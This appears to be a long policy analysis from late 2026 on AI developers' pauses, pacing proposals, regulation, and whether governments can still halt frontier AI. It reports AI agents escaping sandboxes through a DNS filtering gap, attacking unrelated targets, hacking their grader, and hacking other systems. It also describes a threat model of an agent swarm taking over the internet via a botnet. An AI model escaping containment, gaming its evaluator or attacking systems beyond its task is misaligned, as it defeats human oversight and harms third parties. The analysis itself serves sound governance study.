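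By early September, OpenAI's leaders were talking about a slowdown across the industry. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said developers might need to slow down because AI was automating more research and monitoring was becoming less reliable. Two days later, news emerged that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

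Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which appeared that weekend, gave two reasons he had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

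He estimated that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps towards getting it:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
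2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, outside evaluation, and asked governments to require it of everyone else. Outside evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could let rivals see each other's progress, which pacing can require in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The limits on speed were in the second and third steps, which Anthropic could not take alone.

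Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's essay within a day. He describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. AI shares fell that week. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, a more substantial step than agreeing with the essay.

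Some of the plan went ahead. In his second essay, in November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The United States had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures were in place or under way within about eleven weeks, which is quick by the standards of arms control. They make it easier for companies and governments to check on each other, but none of them limits the speed of AI development.

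### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's next pause followed another escape, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents was looking up information inside a sealed training environment, as its task required. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company then stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped running them with access to tools. It said that it would not restart the affected training run and that it might need to pause again.

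OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned of this three weeks later. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during training.

During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about what it might do without permission. On the same day, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026).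 Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards.

OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause probably did set the company back, since it threw away a training run and lost 11 days while rivals kept working. But ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers ran as usual, so the pause gave customers no reason to leave. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month, and chips that are not training a model can often serve customers instead, though it is unknown whether OpenAI used them that way. A company whose test environment leaks also has an ordinary business reason to stop and fix it. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop for repairs, which not every company under competitive pressure would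 do, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that point. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

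The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was much less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, around 6% of the six weeks. The figure comes from the group's model of AI takeoff, which simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The estimate is so low because the delay stops one training run while research and development continue. Researchers can keep improving their methods until January and then train a better model than they could have trained in November. Lifland thinks dangerous capabilities would actually be postponed slightly longer than in the simulation.

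At the same time, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into more capable models. Anthropic has adopted this wait only as an experiment. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought even this short wait could keep a new model from immediately improving the next one. Lifland expected more from it than from the six-week delay. The wait applies to every new model, so it slows the feedback between them. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

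Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same takeoff model to study superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had asked for in September.

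All of these figures come from one model, so the two analyses are not independent. The two-to-three-day estimate also covers only part of what Anthropic was trying to do. If Anthropic's staff secure the weights and find better ways to align the next model before training starts, the six weeks will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might matter more than the delay.

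But the estimate does help gauge how much Anthropic gave up. If researchers lose only two or three days of progress, the company can hardly have fallen six weeks behind in research. It may lose more commercially, because a model that starts training later will probably go on sale later.

### Two companies, two kinds of limit

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed that developers agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company be required to show it has enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

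Reece noticed that Amodei was mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should get. A waiting period is easy to define, but a company could comply with it and still eventually build superintelligence. Someone would have to decide where to set a ceiling on capability, though it would stop development at some point. Constantin reported that OpenAI's proposal does not name the first limit, say who would check compliance, or explain what would happen to a developer that broke it. The students Barrett and Dannenberg studied mostly kept their pledges when they knew where the danger began and broke them when they didn't, so an agreement without a numerical limit might not hold even among sincere companies.

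The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had been discussing for some time. It predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

The AI Futures Project wants stronger measures than either company does. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. They disagree because Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks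 very small, while Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

### Signs that the pressure is hardening

Callander expected an AI industry to turn its growth into political power, and the industry has begun spending on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over stricter state laws. Meta also set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

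So the industry's money is divided, as Callander hoped it would be. But the side that wants fewer rules started with several times as much. A company that favours regulation may also resist particular rules. In October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

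Six weeks later, Amodei proposed letting the government block internal training as well as releases, through a defined administrative process, and letting states go further than federal law in most areas. The criticism may have changed the company's mind, or Anthropic may ask for more in public than it does in private.

Selling shares to the public adds to the pressure from investors. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and that the market's reaction gives them a strong incentive not to slow down, however sincere they are. If a slowdown lowered the share price, employees who own shares would lose savings too.

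Anthropic has tried to protect itself from these incentives. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arrangement in Anthropic's October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

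Public shareholders therefore can't remove Anthropic's leaders for slowing down, but they can still sell their shares. If that lowers the share price, it becomes harder to raise money and to recruit staff who expect to be paid partly in shares. The structure also doesn't make the founders want to slow down. It protects their decisions, including a decision to race, from shareholders who might be more cautious as well as from greedier ones.

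Competition law has become a more direct obstacle to companies slowing down together. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press noted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

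Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to each other. The suit therefore mainly makes it harder for companies to assure one another that they won't race, rather than increasing the reward for racing. This is also one of the easier problems here to fix. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

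Rivalry with China is harder to deal with. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, the United States could delay by only that much before losing its lead. The year or two that Amodei wanted in September is longer, so his plan needs either an agreement with China or a way to hold it back. He favours doing both, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports for tightening controls on chips. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them a little too.

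Chip controls can make an agreement harder to reach. They extend the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down, but they also give Beijing more reason to build its own chips and to doubt that Washington wants anything except to stay ahead. The Soviet Union had similar doubts about the Baruch Plan in 1946.

### Signs that it can still be resisted

On 3 November 2026, American voters approved restrictions on data centre construction in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

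This is some evidence against a simple reading of Callander, because the industry's growth is creating opponents as well as allies. Data centres bring a town visible drawbacks and few permanent jobs, so they are a poor way to win local votes. But the voters were not trying to slow AI down for the sake of safety. A developer who loses in one county can try another county or country, and one who promises cheaper electricity might win the next vote. The votes make building more expensive and show that there are limits to what the industry's political money can achieve, but they don't change what a company gains by racing with the chips it already has.

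The European Union has stronger tools. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion, which it might well accept to avoid falling behind. Losing access to a market of about 450 million people would do it much more harm. On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

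These powers may not cover unreleased models, where the race is fastest. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption puts the testing of such models outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU can penalize a company for the models it sells but not for those it builds and uses internally, which is where recursive self-improvement happens.

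Britain is instead trying to persuade other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for this on 30 November in a speech the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback is that a compact needs the agreement of governments that are racing each other, whereas Parliament could pass a law without anyone else's consent.

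The most surprising change may be in China. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

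The essay makes it harder to defend one of the main arguments for racing, that China would never take these dangers seriously. It does not commit the Chinese government to anything, however, and a government that was behind in a race would have good reason to encourage the leader to worry. Lifland hopes an American pause would produce more public signals of this kind.

President Trump's position has been harder to determine. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says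 AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

A position that changes this much in ten weeks has not locked in. The changes also give companies little reason to expect Washington to bind their rivals, so each has less reason to hold back. Even the most favourable of these statements includes the condition about China. If officials mean it, American guardrails will depend on what Beijing does or on how large the American lead looks at the time.

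### Whether the leaders mean it

A simpler explanation for the talk of restraint is that the leading companies are protecting their position. The company in front stays in front if everybody slows down, and rules that a large developer can afford may ruin a small one. The phrase "pinkie promises", in the headline of Siddiqui's article, is typical of the tone of much of the coverage. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on an earlier essay by Amodei, describes this charge of self-interest as the familiar critique whenever he writes about risk, and rejects it. It presents him as someone unusually close to the frontier who feels a real obligation to describe what he thinks is coming.

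That is a judgement of character, and people who don't share it can find other grounds in the policies. A company that only wanted protection would not ask for the government to have the power to block its internal training, defend states' right to pass stricter laws, or insist that obeying the new rules should not shield it from lawsuits. A long waiting period would inconvenience whichever company had the best model for research, which may be Anthropic. Anthropic also announced its delay five weeks after filing to go public, when bad news was particularly unwelcome.

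Sceptics can point to other items on the same list. Amodei wants governments to require rivals to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already done, and tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. OpenAI's position is similar. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) calls for joint action by frontier developers and government measures that "shift incentives". These proposals would suit a company that was truly stuck in a race, but they would also suit one that was comfortably ahead.

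People can want both safety and an advantage, and the two motives often lead them to support the same policy. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly out of commercial self-interest, and the limits still worked. If outsiders can verify compliance with a rule and a government enforces it, nobody needs to know why a company asked for the rule. Motives matter more for voluntary restraint, because a company that slows down only to help its position will stop holding back once that no longer helps.

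Mowshowitz also has a criticism of Anthropic that applies even if the company is sincere. Its strategy is a "race to the top", in which it stays near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, but racing also gives them more reason to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, and says that setting an example also works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz thinks the tradeoff is a bad one because even the safety practices at "the top" are badly inadequate, so everyone would reach superintelligence sooner without sufficient precautions.

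### What the companies have paid so far

| Slowdown in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Other training | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its newest models | ChatGPT and services for developers | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Research | At least six weeks |

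In each case the company stopped one part of its work for a short time and kept its customers. That is more than any of them did in 2023, and it shows that competition doesn't make every pause impossible. But the harm a pause does to a company doesn't rise in proportion to its length. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stopped all progress for six weeks, it would lose half its lead and still have the best model. If it stopped for six months, it would be three months behind, and customers and staff would start to leave. A company could therefore be willing to stop for six weeks but not for six months. These pauses did even less harm than a full six-week stop would have, because most research continued.

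The comparison with 2023 is also less informative than it looks, because companies now have much more to lose by stopping and have also seen their own agents break out and attack other people's computers. Whether a company pauses shows only whether its fear or its incentive to race was stronger at the time. That companies now pause a little is therefore compatible with an incentive that has grown a great deal, as long as their fear has grown too, and equally compatible with one that has barely changed.

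Anthropic lost more by holding back its first chatbot in 2022, partly from concern about starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic lost the lead in a huge new market. But nobody at Anthropic could have known this in advance, so the decision doesn't show that the company would have knowingly accepted the loss. In February 2026, when the consequences of a pause were easier to foresee, Anthropic rewrote its promise.

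A company would provide much better evidence by keeping to a delay after a rival had overtaken it, or by accepting a law that allowed an agency to extend its waiting periods. The first opportunity may come in January, when Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. It said its delay would last "at least" six weeks, and a competitor may have released a better model just before the decision.

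## Can the point of no return be seen in advance?

Anthropic's decision in January will show how much one company is prepared to lose. Governments have a harder problem, because they may one day want to stop AI development and find that they no longer can. They would like some warning before that happens. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists what could take the option away and concludes that no reliable warning exists. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an eventual international halt to frontier AI. He published the paper in June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

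### What governments would need to keep

Barnett counts the option as preserved if major governments that came to see further development as unacceptably risky could still restrict it enough. Under the demanding restrictions he has in mind, states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. Each state would also let others check its compliance. People could keep using existing models.

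The plan targets training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips can run it. Barnett therefore wants states to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. He includes models that are harmless themselves but could do much of the work of building a dangerous successor.

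He describes fifteen ways of losing the option, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Monitoring that someone can defeat | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spread across many small sites; research restrictions that fail | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer |
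| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people |
| Political feasibility | Company influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Governments could lose track of chips because smugglers move them, companies legally sell them to more and more buyers, and states that expect a ban may stockpile them. New chips are easier to track than old ones because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. If states stopped trusting the monitoring, they could still switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too.

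A limit on compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, and those discoveries can't be undone. A dangerous model would be just as permanent, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

Among the political changes, Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. He doesn't defend the individual ratings, but these two seem roughly right. An industry can lose its political allies within months after a scandal or an election, whereas a bank that has rebuilt its work around AI might need years to change back. However, Barnett also lists company influence as something that makes dependence worse, so a reversible problem can lead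 to one that is harder to reverse if governments leave it alone. His rating of company influence may also be too optimistic because, if Callander is right, the companies influence the same legislators who would have to curb that influence.

### Unable or unwilling

Barnett treats two kinds of failure together. Governments may become unable to restrain AI, for example because they can't find the chips or contain a leaked model. Or they may still be able to restrain it but no longer be willing to, because too many voters, companies and generals want development to continue. Only the second kind is strictly a matter of incentives, since a government that couldn't find the chips would fail even if nobody gained by racing.

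All five of the changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse make governments less able to act. He doesn't put any of the political changes in that category, so by his ratings, a government that has lost the will to act can usually recover it. But it may do so too late. While governments are unwilling, chips spread, methods improve, and companies may train a model that nobody can verifiably delete. Incentives that lock in for five years could therefore do permanent damage, even if they then weaken.

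As restrictions become harder to enforce, people also become less willing to adopt them. A restriction that inspectors can't verify provides less safety, so fewer people will think it worthwhile. It is also more expensive to enforce, because inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller sites, and it gives each government more reason to fear that its rival is cheating.

Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to monitor, but it would also give a handful of very large companies more money and political weight, which could make governments less willing to use the monitoring.

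### A test for irresistibility

To test whether an incentive is practically irresistible, an analyst can choose one actor and one act of restraint, then estimate what the actor would lose by it, minus what it would gain in safety. The analyst can then ask which coalitions could compensate the actor for this net loss, and whether they have shown any sign of doing so.

Suppose Anthropic paused training new models for six months but kept selling its existing ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites figures from the company's filing. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. The two annual rates were calculated differently, but together they suggest growth of about 9% a month. At that pace, Anthropic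 would earn about $55 billion in revenue over six months without a pause.

| What happens during the pause | Revenue over six months | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stay flat | $40.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Sales shrink by 5% a month | $34 billion | $21 billion |
| Anthropic stops selling altogether | 0 | $55 billion |

A training pause might therefore cost $15 billion to $21 billion in revenue. The loss of profit could be smaller, because the idle chips could do other work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their chip use in the research it analysed fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Being able to reassign chips makes a narrow pause cheaper for a company but also less effective.

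The loss could be much larger if a rival took the lead and customers never came back. Fortune reported a valuation of almost $1 trillion, so a 10% fall would cost shareholders almost $100 billion. Anthropic also places some value on safety, since it accepted a delay of at least six weeks without compensation, but nobody outside the company knows how much it values safety.

Anthropic could hardly absorb the loss by itself. It was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). But it has committed to pay $70.7 billion, almost all of it for computing, in the year from October 2026, and under some of the contracts it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Half of that, for six months, is about $35 billion. If sales stayed flat, Anthropic would have about $5 billion left for everything else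 over those six months. If sales shrank by 5% a month, revenue wouldn't cover the commitments.

If all the leading developers paused together, customers would have no better model to switch to, and the loss might fall below $15 billion. The largest European fine, about $2.4 billion on an $81 billion turnover, would not be enough to bring about a joint pause. Six months' exclusion from the European market would cost Anthropic about $8 billion if a fifth of its sales were European, only about half of what it would lose if its sales stayed flat.

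The US government clearly has the means. It spends about $7 trillion a year, so $20 billion would be about 0.3% of its budget, and it could order a pause without paying for one. But Congress has passed no law that would let it do so, and the president opposes robust regulation. Money also can't settle the government's worry about falling behind China, because that would take an assurance from Beijing.

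In December 2026, the incentive is too strong for Anthropic to resist alone, and the federal government could overcome it but hasn't offered to. By definition, the incentive is therefore practically irresistible for now. It is too early to say that the point of no return has passed, because another serious incident could change what Congress and the president are willing to do. Political will is also the weakest part of the test, because it is hard to measure before a vote, whereas anyone with the filings can estimate the cost of a pause.

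The test is more useful when repeated. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about $8 billion a quarter in the first half and $17 billion in the third quarter. The revenue at stake in a pause roughly doubled within months, while the federal budget did not. The subsidy needed in Arthur's model grows with the lead in much the same way. A fine set as a share of turnover rises with revenue, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation becomes a weaker deterrent each quarter as revenue grows.

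### Chips and the compute needed

Several other figures might show how much room for action remains. Chips are the easiest to count. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration may help monitoring, but it doesn't rule out growth in the absolute number of chips that governments can't find, which is what worries Barnett. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, so their total compute still grew if world capacity rose by more than 28%. It almost certainly did, since OpenAI's capacity alone grew about 17-fold in two years, according to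 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a government that wanted to restrain them could act through a few cloud companies. This would be convenient as long as those companies cooperated. The data include less information about smuggled chips and secret military sites, which matter most to a ban.

The compute needed for a given capability is falling, but nobody knows how fast. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose the largest cluster that inspectors would miss has a thousandth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Better methods would close that gap in 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast rate. Inspections would then fail sometime between 2028 and 2033, which is too wide a range to plan around. If hidden clusters also grew, they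 would fail sooner.

The source of the savings also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. If the same is true of frontier models, restrictions on research into algorithms would miss most of the progress. But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than some frontier models, and the balance may be different at the larger scale.

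One threshold for regulating AI is already becoming less effective. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this news really bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another reader replied that Kaplan was describing most of the released models, so the strongest ones may well have used more. A threshold that covers only a company's best models is still useful, but less so than its designers intended.

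OpenAI has proposed a limit based on perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. A developer couldn't get around such a limit just by using compute more efficiently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning after pretraining while its perplexity score stayed the same.

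### AI research done by AI

Barnett's plan relies on restricting research, which becomes much harder once AI can do the research. The share of AI research that AI already does may therefore be the most important indicator, but it is one of the hardest to interpret.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still made most of the important choices. Agents did very little high-level planning, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it isn't directly comparable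 with OpenAI's figure because it measures something different.

Whether research is going faster matters more. METR studied this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

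Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong.

The same work supplies the best evidence for Barnett's view that people may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the autumn, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded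 from the published evidence that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, sixteen weeks before the review came out.

So a company with all the data and outsiders with unusual access to it could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold. The stakes were limited in this case. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and an early-warning threshold is supposed to come well before a point of no return. Measurement is also improving. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it found that Anthropic relied on a staff survey too small and too vague to show much about the risk. Six months later, METR could use internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees.

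*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, takes a position between these two. It concludes that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out, but that better indicators would still give a clearer picture than the patchy information companies now volunteer.

Evaluators can run out of tasks hard enough to measure what new models can do. Anthropic noted in June that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview was able to work for "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks. METR has since built harder ones, but evaluators have to keep doing this as models improve, and they could fall behind at a bad moment.

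The gap between companies' internal models and the ones they sell is even harder to track, because most of the evidence is confidential. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this gap corresponds to the deployment lag, which can undermine pacing if it grows too long. Even a constant lag hides more as progress speeds up. If METR's central estimate is right, a three-month delay in releasing a model at Anthropic now hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before. A longer lag also doesn't show by itself whether a company is testing carefully or racing in private.

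### Spending and dependence

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Investors are watching for signs of a return, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

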